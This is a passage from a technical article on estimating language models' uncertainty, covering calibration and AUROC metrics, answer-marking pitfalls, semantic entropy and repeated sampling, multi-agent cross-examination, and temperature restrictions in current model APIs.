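# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from its API and from its internal activations

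## What is being estimated, and how is an estimate judged?

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. It answers questions in the same fluent prose whether the answer is right or wrong, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little to go on. Uncertainty estimation tries to give each answer a number that shows how far to trust it. A system could use a good estimate to decide when to decline to answer, check a source, pass the question to a stronger model or call in a human expert (Wang and Zhang, 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*). Researchers have proposed many estimation methods, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 of them. The methods differ in how much access to the model they need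 and in what they measure.

### One question on its way through a model

One question in TriviaQA, a large collection of quiz questions, is "What was Marie Curie's country of birth?" The reference answer is Poland. A language model first splits the question into tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which recomputes the list at every token position, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one position is called a hidden state or activation. A model with 32 layers that reads a ten-token question computes 320 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long, before it starts writing an answer.

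From the last hidden state at the final position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose "Poland" gets 0.80, "Warsaw" 0.08 and "Russia" 0.05, with the remainder thinly spread over everything else. The software then picks a token. It can always take the likeliest one (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature that makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. The new token joins the text and the whole computation runs again. So the probability of a complete answer *y* to a question *x* is a product over its *T* tokens:

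p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each token's probability is at most one and usually less, so the product tends to be low for long answers, whether or not they are true. Six tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of 0.53, and twelve give 0.28.

What someone outside the company can see depends on their access to the model. With **text-only access**, the user sends a prompt and gets back only text, such as "Poland". The user can also ask the same question ten more times, or ask the model how sure it is. With **probability access**, the API (the interface through which other programs query the model) also returns token probabilities, usually as logarithms, or logprobs, so the user can see the 0.80. With **activation access**, the user can read the hidden states as well, which normally requires having the model's weights, the billions of numbers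 that define it. Probes, small classifiers that predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct, require activation access.

The literature uses the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box instead, but draws the lines between them inconsistently. *GENUINE* (2025) counts token probabilities as grey-box and hidden activations as white-box, which matches the three levels above. *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package, classes token-probability methods as white-box, even though they work through any API that returns the probabilities. Wang and Zhang, and Agnimo and colleagues, also use white-box in this broad way. Writers on auditing draw the lines differently again. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), grey-box access can include sampling probabilities or the activations of inner neurons, and white-box access means full access, including the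 ability to fine-tune the model. A claim that "white-box methods beat black-box methods" might therefore be about logprobs, which some APIs return, or about hidden states, which outsiders almost never get, so the reader has to check how the paper uses the terms.

### Four things people call uncertainty

Agnimo and colleagues note that the field has no universally accepted formal definition of uncertainty. In practice, the word covers at least four things: the spread of a model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, the probability that a particular answer is correct, the model's lack of relevant knowledge, and ambiguity in the question.

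Spread is a property of the question, while correctness is a property of a particular answer. If ten samples give "Poland" seven times and "Russia" three times, there is one amount of spread, but the two answers deserve different confidence. Wang and Zhang distinguish uncertainty U(x), which depends only on the question, from confidence C(x, y), which also depends on the answer. Many methods estimate uncertainty but are then used as if they estimated confidence.

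Statistics has older names for ignorance and ambiguity. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, follow the standard usage, in which *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data or a better model, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data itself and cannot be removed by training. They class ambiguous phrases and questions with several valid answers as aleatoric. Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, object that this fits language badly, because a user can reduce the uncertainty by rewording an ambiguous question, and a choice among several good answers is not noise. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because the remedies differ. A system should look up a fact it lacks or abstain, but if the question is unclear, it should ask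 what the user meant.

It is easy to find cases where the four come apart.

- *Spread without ignorance.* Ask for an animal that lives in the desert. A model that knows many will say camel, then scorpion, then fennec fox. Every answer is right. If N equally good answers share the probability, each gets 1/N, and the usual uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of the probability, comes to log N. The score rises with the number of animals the model knows.
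- *Error without spread.* A model can give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely repeated answers differ in meaning, was about as good as a coin toss at telling these errors from correct answers, and sometimes worse.
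- *Ignorance without error.* A model with no idea which of two candidates is right will still be right half the time.
- *Ambiguity without ignorance.* Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the question of which rock is the most common in the Earth's crust. Mafic rocks dominate under the oceans and granite dominates in the continents. A model could know both facts perfectly and still waver.

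Goloburda and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these. They took questions with several known answers and used GPT-5 to draft three versions of each, which human annotators then accepted, edited or rejected. The first version has a single correct answer. The second accepts any one of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out the context needed to tell what the question is about, so the right response is to ask for clarification. This produced 539 matched triplets, on which they tested five models with 16 scoring methods that use only text and token probabilities. Answer lengths were comparable across the three versions, so length doesn't explain any difference in scores between them.

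The two complications had opposite effects on the uncertainty scores. When several answers were valid, correct answers got higher uncertainty scores, as in the desert case. When context was missing, the models mostly answered under one interpretation. Llama-3.1-8B produced a clarifying question for 3.5% of the unclear questions, and GPT-4.1 for none of the 539. Because the samples for a question kept to the same interpretation, they agreed, and the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary mistakes.

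Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead find that, on ambiguous questions in their data, the error rate is about the same whether the uncertainty score is high or low. The two results are compatible because the papers mark answers differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept any plausible answer, so a model that is uncertain between mafic rock and granite is marked correct for either one. Goloburda and colleagues count every committed answer to an unclear question as a failure. Both results show that a score can fail on ambiguous questions without any change in what the model has learned.

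Researchers who care about knowledge therefore prefer clear factual questions, where the four senses mostly vary together. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, aims to measure only whether a model has the knowledge to answer, and treats any remaining ambiguity in its test questions as negligible. That assumption may be somewhat optimistic, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that roughly 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous, even though nobody designed them to be.

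### Calibration and ranking

In nearly every experiment in this field, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the confidence scores. The target is therefore the probability that a particular answer is correct, whatever the method measures directly. Researchers can make the comparison in several ways, which can give very different results.

**Calibration error** asks whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Of the answers with confidence 0.8, about 80% should be correct. To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

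calibration error = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

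**Selective answering** measures what a user would gain from a confidence estimate. The system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and evaluators track how the accuracy of those answers changes as the threshold rises.

These ideas predate their use with language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the background literature to papers from 1950 and 1970.

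Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are three sets of confidence scores its answers might have.

| Confidence scores | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy if the system answers only its six most confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 60% on average |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 60% on average |
| 0.6 on the right answers, 0.5 on the wrong ones | 0.44 | 0.196 | 1 | 100% |

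The top row has one group, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the gap is 0.30. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The bottom row has two groups. The six right answers have confidence 0.6 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.4. The four wrong answers have confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.5. The calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.44, which is the worst of the three rows. But every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, and a user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.55 sees no mistakes.

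The estimate in the middle row, by contrast, is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answer to believe, because it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy.

Bad calibration is much easier to fix than scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones. With some marked answers, we can learn a new scale that maps 0.6 to nearly 1 and 0.5 to nearly 0, which makes the bottom row close to perfect. No change of scale can fix the top row, because its scores don't separate the answers. This is one reason so many papers report AUROC. Another is that many scores, such as semantic entropy, are not probabilities, so calibration error is meaningless for them until someone converts them into probabilities.

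Calibration error also depends on how answers are grouped. If the bottom row's ten answers fell into a single wide group, average confidence would be 0.56 against an accuracy of 0.60, and the error would drop from 0.44 to 0.04 with no change in the confidence scores. The Brier score needs no groups and reflects both qualities, which is why the bottom row scores best on it despite its poor calibration. However, a single Brier score doesn't show which quality is lacking.

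AUROC doesn't measure how often the model is right. A model that gets 99 questions out of 100 wrong can still have an AUROC of 1. AUROC also doesn't provide a threshold, so an auditor who wants to claim that answers above some score are at least 95% reliable needs calibration, or at least marked answers to the same sort of questions.

Papers often summarize selective answering with one number, the prediction–rejection ratio. Agnimo and colleagues define it as an uncertainty score's gain over random rejection, divided by the gain of an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first. A value of one matches the oracle, zero matches random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random. Methods tend to do worse on this measure when different kinds of uncertainty are mixed. Goloburda and colleagues found that semantic entropy, averaged over five models, scored 0.589 on questions with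 one answer, 0.429 on questions with several, and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and unclear questions. The models' stated confidence scored 0.611, 0.262 and 0.422 on the same three sets. The drop also occurs in newer models. For GPT-5.6, a method that measures agreement among sampled answers scored 0.623, 0.180 and 0.202. There were exceptions among the smaller models. For Qwen-2.5-14B, seven of the 16 methods scored slightly higher on questions with several answers than on questions with one, perhaps because a small model knows only one of the answers and keeps repeating it.

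A high score on a benchmark of single-answer trivia is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how well an uncertainty estimate will work with real users.

### Who marks the answers?

All these measures assume that the answers were marked correctly, but marking is less reliable than it looks. Tens of thousands of answers are too many to mark by hand, so a rule or another language model compares each one with a reference. A strict marker could reject a defensible answer even to the Curie question, because Warsaw belonged to the Russian Empire in 1867 and "the Russian Empire" would not match the reference.

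Random marking errors do limited harm. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out what happens if each mark flips with probability *p*, regardless of the answer:

AUROC with noisy marks = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

When right and wrong answers are equally common, flipping one mark in ten lowers a method's measured AUROC from a true value of 0.90 to 0.82, or from 0.70 to 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5 and the gap between them narrows, but the better method still scores higher, given enough data.

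Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that AUROC is systematically distorted when the marker and the method share a bias, and they show that answer length is a real case of this. For years the usual marker was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. Against the reference "Poland", the reply "Poland" scores 1. The reply "Marie Curie was born in Poland" has one matching word out of six and scores 0.29, so a pass mark of 0.3, which several studies have used, marks it wrong. The probability of an answer is a product that shrinks with every token, so a method that uses it gives long answers low confidence. The marker also fails long answers, so the two agree because of length, whether or not the answers are correct.

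The method used to mark answers as correct can change which uncertainty estimate looks better. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares marking by ROUGE-L with marking by a language model, on Mistral-7B's answers to real Google search queries. With ROUGE-L, perplexity (a score based on the average log-probability per token) reached an AUROC of 0.852, slightly above semantic entropy at 0.836. With the language model, perplexity fell to 0.584, well below semantic entropy at 0.729. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, however, both methods scored somewhat higher with the language model than with ROUGE-L.

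On present evidence, language-model judges are the better markers. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with them best. *The Illusion of Progress* also compared markers with humans and reports an agreement score of 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. Its sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so it probably exaggerates how bad ROUGE-L is on an ordinary sample. However, a judge can mark the same answer differently on a second run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, a method's AUROC can have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, about the size of many published differences between methods, and that averaging over four judges roughly halves it. The shared-bias problem also returns if the judge is the model whose uncertainty is being tested, or if a probe is trained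 on one judge's marks and then evaluated by the same judge.

The choice of marker can also make a method look better than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the marking rule that gave each method its best result. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in about 13% of their comparisons when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% when they used the rule that favored it most.

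Answer length may not be only a nuisance. In the experiments of Santilli and colleagues, it looked competitive as an uncertainty score when answers were marked by word overlap but came last when judges marked them. Yet Ielanskyi and colleagues found answer length among the top three methods in 31% of comparisons with averaged judges, ahead of ordinary semantic entropy at 13%. A model that lacks the fact may ramble, in which case length is informative and takes very little compute to measure. Agnimo and colleagues therefore include the number of tokens in the answer as a competing method. If a method can't outperform a word count, its results don't establish that it measures anything deeper, whatever level of access it needs.

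## How much uncertainty does repeated sampling reveal?

Repeated sampling needs only text access to a model. The user asks the same question several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can differ, and measures how much they agree. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer will reply Paris each time, while one that hasn't may reply Naples, Rome and Berlin. The method assumes, as *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly, that the more an answer differs from the model's other answers, the more likely it is to be wrong.

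### From votes to semantic entropy

The simplest version is agreement voting. If ten answers to the Curie question come out as seven for Poland, two for Russia and one for France, the system returns Poland with a confidence of 0.7. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, tested a voting rule on Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered every question five times, and the system returned an answer only if at least three agreed. Compared with a single greedy answer, voting took five times the work and slightly improved accuracy on the questions answered. Claude's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.3%, with about 13% of questions left unanswered with both methods. Llama's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.4%, and its unanswered share rose from 0.8% to 3.5%.

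Voting needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for multiple-choice letters but hard for prose. For longer text, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several more passages from the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original passage against them. It treats a sentence as suspect if the other passages don't support it. The check can compare word sequences or numerical representations of meaning, or ask a language model whether a passage supports the sentence.

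Semantic entropy applies a stricter test of sameness to short answers. It takes three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Sort them into groups with the same meaning. A smaller language model, trained to recognize when one statement follows from another (entailment), compares the answers in pairs. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other. The procedure takes the answers one at a time, adds each to an existing group if it passes the test, and otherwise starts a new group.
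3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p(C) is the share of the answers that fall in group C:

semantic entropy = − Σ p(C) × log p(C)

The test has to check entailment in both directions because "Warsaw, Poland" entails "Poland" but not the reverse. As a result, a model that alternates between these answers gets a positive entropy even though they don't conflict.

For the seven–two–one split, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

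| How ten answers split | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| all different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The leading answer's vote share doesn't depend on how the other votes are divided, so it is the same when ten samples split 7, 2, 1 as when they split 7, 1, 1, 1. Entropy is lower for an even split between two answers than for 7, 2, 1, even though each answer in the even split has only half the votes. Because entropy describes the question rather than any one answer, vote share is the more natural score for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

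Someone with access to token probabilities can use them instead of counts. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) describes how to add up the probabilities of the distinct answers in each group and then rescale the totals so that they sum to one. Kossen and colleagues used counts, which work well without token probabilities and avoid the problem of comparing answers of different lengths.

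Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues published the journal version in *Nature* in 2024. They drew ten answers per question and used entailment models such as DeBERTa to group them, which can require comparing up to 45 pairs in both directions. Kossen and colleagues estimated that sampling methods take five to ten times as much computation as a single answer, so they trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. As Ciosek and colleagues explain, the *Nature* paper addresses confabulations, in which a model adds spurious facts at random, rather than errors in general.

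Later comparisons show that repeated sampling gives a useful but limited signal on short factual questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on three datasets. For one of those models, two versions of SelfCheckGPT scored between 0.55 and 0.69 on the same datasets. With five samples per question, Feng and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.69 on Llama 3 70B.

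### Similarity graphs and Bayesian estimates

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision on every pair of answers. Similarity methods instead score each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). These scores form a graph in which each point is an answer and each link is weighted by the similarity of the two answers it joins. In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) proposed several ways to summarize such a graph. One amounts to an answer's average similarity to all the others. If the similarity is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, each "Poland" in the 7, 2, 1 split matches six of the other nine answers and scores 0.67. Each "Russia" scores 0.11 and "France" scores 0. Unlike semantic entropy, this method gives each answer its own confidence score.

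Degrees of similarity also suit outputs that entailment handles badly. Bhattacharjya and colleagues applied the approach to summaries and database queries as well as questions. They sampled at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, computed the similarity of every pair of outputs, and trained a classifier on a small set of labeled examples to turn the similarities into a probability that an output is correct. These probabilities were better calibrated than those from the methods they compared against. For short factual answers, however, the graph does not clearly help. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the three graph summaries scored about 0.77 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.64 on Llama 3 70B, a little below semantic entropy on both models. A related method that computes entropy from graded similarities tied with semantic entropy.

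Other work tries to estimate uncertainty from fewer samples. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, but they don't rule out the model answering differently on another draw. Ciosek and colleagues therefore treat the probability of each meaning as unknown and calculate a range of plausible values. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every split of probability between them starts out equally plausible. After ten identical samples, their formula gives an expected entropy of 0.25 nats.

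The full method of Ciosek and colleagues adds two things to the basic formula. First, it uses the probabilities of the sampled answers to set a lower bound on each meaning's share. If an answer has probability 0.8, its meaning must have a share of at least 0.8, so even one sample is informative, whereas simple counting always gives an entropy of 0 from one sample. Second, it stops early on easy questions and draws more samples on hard ones. On average, it needed 59% of the samples that the *Nature* procedure needed to reach the same AUROC. Ciosek and colleagues describe the lower bound as key to their good results, but a user with text-only access can't compute it without the answer probabilities. That user can still use the basic formula but may not save as many samples.

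### Errors that repeat

None of these refinements helps when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. The vote share is then 1, the entropy is 0 and the samples are perfectly similar, just as they are when the model consistently gives the right answer.

Across four models and two datasets, Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. The low scores follow largely from the definition of consistent errors, because complete agreement gives the lowest possible entropy and a correct answer can only have equal or higher entropy. The frequency of consistent errors is therefore more informative than the low scores.

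Li and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, ten times each. About 12% of its wrong answers were identical in all ten runs. The share with the same meaning in all ten must be at least as high, since answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. Tan and colleagues compared nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of mistakes as models grow, and repeated sampling catches a smaller share. These models date from 2024, and whether the trend continues in much stronger models is an open question.

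Common misconceptions are a likely source of errors that a model repeats across samples. In Feng and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular false beliefs, semantic entropy scored only 0.57 for Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.55 for Llama 3 70B, close to guessing. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more generally in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

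Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning models to express the same correct answer in many different wordings, hoping that wrong answers would then vary in meaning as well. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.73 to 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning without varied wordings already raised it to 0.80, so part of the gain didn't come from diversity. Only the developer can apply this fix, since an outside auditor can't retrain a deployed model, and a retrained copy would no longer be the model under audit.

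### Asking from several angles

An auditor can reword the question to reveal variation that repeating a single prompt misses. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer to one wording but the right answer to another, because the wording affects which facts it retrieves. Ganesh and Shokri found more than 50% inconsistency in models' answers across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, which tests for medical hallucinations.

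Feng and colleagues built a method around this, called DiverseAgentEntropy. It works as follows.

1. The model writes several questions that all require the fact in question. Some reword the original, and others approach it from a different side. For the Curie question, one might ask which country's capital was Curie's birthplace.
2. Five copies of the model each answer one of the questions. Feng and colleagues call the copies agents.
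3. In each round, an agent sees the question and answer of another agent that disagrees with it, and either keeps or changes its own answer to the original question. The exchange ends when all agree, when every agent has kept its answer for two rounds running, or when the rounds run out.
4. The method computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to agents that changed their minds often. An agent's weight is proportional to R − r + 1, where R is the number of rounds and r is the number of rounds in which it changed its answer.

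Suppose four agents answer Poland in all four rounds, while a fifth changes its answer twice and ends on Russia. The steady agents have a weight of 5 each and the fifth has a weight of 3, so Poland gets 20/23 of the total weight, or 0.87, and the entropy is 0.39 nats. Without the weights, the entropy would be 0.50 nats. A strict version of the method declines to answer when the entropy exceeds 0.67 nats, the value for a 60–40 split.

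Across five datasets combined, the method reached an AUROC of 0.833 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.713 on Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.792 and 0.694 for semantic entropy. The largest gain was on FreshQA, a set of questions about current and changing facts, where Claude's score rose from 0.694 to 0.836. On TruthfulQA the method scored only 0.62 and 0.59, so the discussion mostly failed to correct popular misconceptions.

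With the strict version, Claude was right on 88.3% of the questions it answered, but it declined 21.6% of them all, so it got 69.2% of all questions right, slightly fewer than the 70.7% it got by answering once. With a more lenient version, Claude was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, but it declined fewer and got 73.1% of all questions right, more than by answering once. When Claude answered five rewordings of each question without any exchange between agents, its accuracy was 81.5%, no better than when it answered the original question repeatedly.

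Feng and colleagues also found that, on questions where all the agents eventually agreed on the right answer, an average of 19% of the first-round answers were wrong. They take this as evidence that the model had the knowledge but had failed to retrieve it. That is plausible, but the exchange could also have improved the answers by giving each agent more text to reason from. The difference between first and final answers matters for an audit because an ordinary user gets the first answer, while the final one indicates what the model can work out with several prompts and a discussion.

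Agreement among the agents doesn't prove knowledge either. The paper includes a theorem that the weighted answers converge on the model's true belief, but it assumes that the model knows the answer and that nearly every round brings the agents closer to it. Feng and colleagues also tested 50 questions whose answers the model definitely didn't know. The agents ended on "I don't know" in 54% of cases and failed to converge in 36%. In the other 10% they converged on a wrong answer, so cross-examination doesn't catch every consistent error. The method also needs many model calls. Five agents and four rounds can take about 25 calls for the answers, plus more to write the questions.

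### Is the question unclear, or does the model not know?

High entropy is also hard to interpret. If a model's answers to the question about the Earth's crust split evenly between mafic rock and granite, the cause may be missing knowledge or only ambiguity about which part of the crust is meant. Taking more samples with the same wording can't distinguish between these causes.

One way to separate them is to write out the possible readings and sample answers to each. The entropy of the pooled answers then divides exactly into two parts:

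total entropy = average entropy within each reading + entropy due to the difference between readings

Suppose the model answers mafic rock ten times when the question specifies the oceanic crust, and granite ten times when it specifies the continents. The pooled answers split evenly, so their total entropy is 0.69 nats. The entropy within each reading of the question is 0, so all of the spread comes from the ambiguity. If the model instead split evenly between the two rocks on both clarified questions, the entropy within each reading would be 0.69 nats, and missing knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

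This test requires a list of the readings that matter, and sampling the model often won't produce one. Goloburda and colleagues found that models mostly answered unclear questions under a single interpretation, which leaves little entropy to divide. The test also doesn't cover questions with many valid answers, such as a request to name a desert animal, where answers can vary harmlessly even though the question has one clear reading. Ciosek and colleagues measure both kinds of uncertainty together and leave separating them to later work, though they expect that doing so would almost certainly improve detection.

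### What ten samples miss

Rare answers are hard to see. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that n independent samples all miss an answer with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten samples therefore miss an answer with probability 0.01 about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers looking for hidden knowledge have drawn 1,000 answers per question for this reason, but even then there is a 37% chance of missing an answer with probability 0.001.

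Even when every sample agrees, the model may sometimes give other answers. A model that gives its most common answer 75% of the time will still repeat it ten times in about one of every eighteen sets of ten samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 15 samples will all contain that answer 46% of the time, so the error can be labeled consistent in one run of an experiment and varying in the next.

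Temperature also affects how often samples agree. A temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favor the most likely token. In the Curie example, "Poland" had a probability of 0.80. If each token is treated as a complete answer, ten samples at temperature 1 are all "Poland" 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the same model produces "Poland" with a probability of about 0.99, and all ten samples are "Poland" 87% of the time.

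Published rates of consistent error are hard to compare because studies sample at different temperatures. Tan and colleagues used 0.5, Li and colleagues 0.8, and Kossen and colleagues 1. Some errors that look consistent at 0.5 would probably vary at 1.

### Who can still set the temperature?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose any temperature. Users of the strongest commercial models mostly can't.

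Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, as well as top_p and top_k, which limit sampling to the most likely tokens. The same restrictions apply to Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for requests that include these settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*. The restrictions began with Claude Opus 4.7. RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Beta::MessageCreateParams*, which documents Anthropic's software library, lists Opus 4.6 as the last release before top_p and top_k were restricted.

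Restricted settings don't always cause an error. They have no effect on requests to Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. An experimenter who requests temperature 0 there will get ordinary random samples without warning, and could mistake them for greedy answers.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top_p unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer. OpenAI's general reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists temperatures from 0 to 2 but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. The page's example requests use the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

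| Model | Can the user set the temperature? | Can the user turn off reasoning before the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes, except at the highest effort levels |

There is less evidence on Google's models. A code example in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to an independent programming library, sets a temperature of 0.3 for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. This suggests Google accepted the setting for that model, but the guide isn't official Google documentation and doesn't cover Gemini 4.

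### Sampling at a fixed temperature, after hidden reasoning

Repeated sampling is still useful when the temperature is fixed. The fixed value appears to be 1, at least for some models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only value Amazon's cloud service accepts for that model, and a user's error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the same restriction for GPT-5 nano. At temperature 1, the software draws from the model's probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. If 70 of 100 sampled answers are Poland, then roughly 70% of users who send that prompt will get Poland. That share is arguably more relevant to an auditor of a deployed product than the share at temperature 0.5.

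Researchers usually grade one greedy answer for correctness and use random samples to estimate the model's uncertainty about it. The auditor can't use greedy decoding, so they need to grade a substitute, such as the most common answer. They also can't raise the temperature to bring out rare answers, so the only way to find them is to draw more samples.

Hidden reasoning changes what the samples mean. A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning *r* and then an answer *y*, so the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

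p(y | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Every request samples a new chain of reasoning, so when the final answers agree, different chains have reached the same answer. That is stronger evidence than the same quick guess repeated. But by default, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returns only the final answer, and on request it adds a summary of its reasoning. Judged by its final answers, a model would look certain even if every chain went back and forth between two candidates before settling on the same one.

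A toy calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of choosing one answer and a 40% chance of choosing another each time it considers a question, and its reasoning consists of considering the question 25 times and taking the majority. The model then gives the favored answer about 85% of the time, and the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.43 nats, whether the favored answer is right or wrong. Real reasoning can also catch errors that a quick answer would contain. Low entropy after reasoning could therefore come from better knowledge or merely from choosing the same answer more consistently, and it's impossible to tell which from the final answers alone.

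Where the API allows it, an auditor can sample with reasoning on and off and compare the spread of the answers. On GPT-6.1 Terra, the auditor can set the temperature only with reasoning off, but those results apply to a mode that many users never see.

Repeated sampling is also expensive. Newer OpenAI models reject the setting that once returned several answers to one request, so each sample needs its own request, and Anthropic bills for reasoning tokens as output. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If an answer takes 2,000 tokens including the reasoning, sampling one question ten times costs $0.80. Having a good chance of seeing an answer that the model gives 1% of the time takes 300 samples, which cost $24. Asking from several angles is also expensive, but it works on every model in the table because it needs no control over sampling.

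## Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

A user can get an answer and the model's stated confidence in it with one request, instead of drawing ten samples or even 300. This works on any model with text-only access, whatever sampling settings the API allows. Unlike semantic entropy, the stated confidence applies to a particular answer, and it already looks like a probability. Whether it matches how often such answers are correct depends on the model, the questions and, more than one might expect, how the user asks for it.

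### Ways of asking

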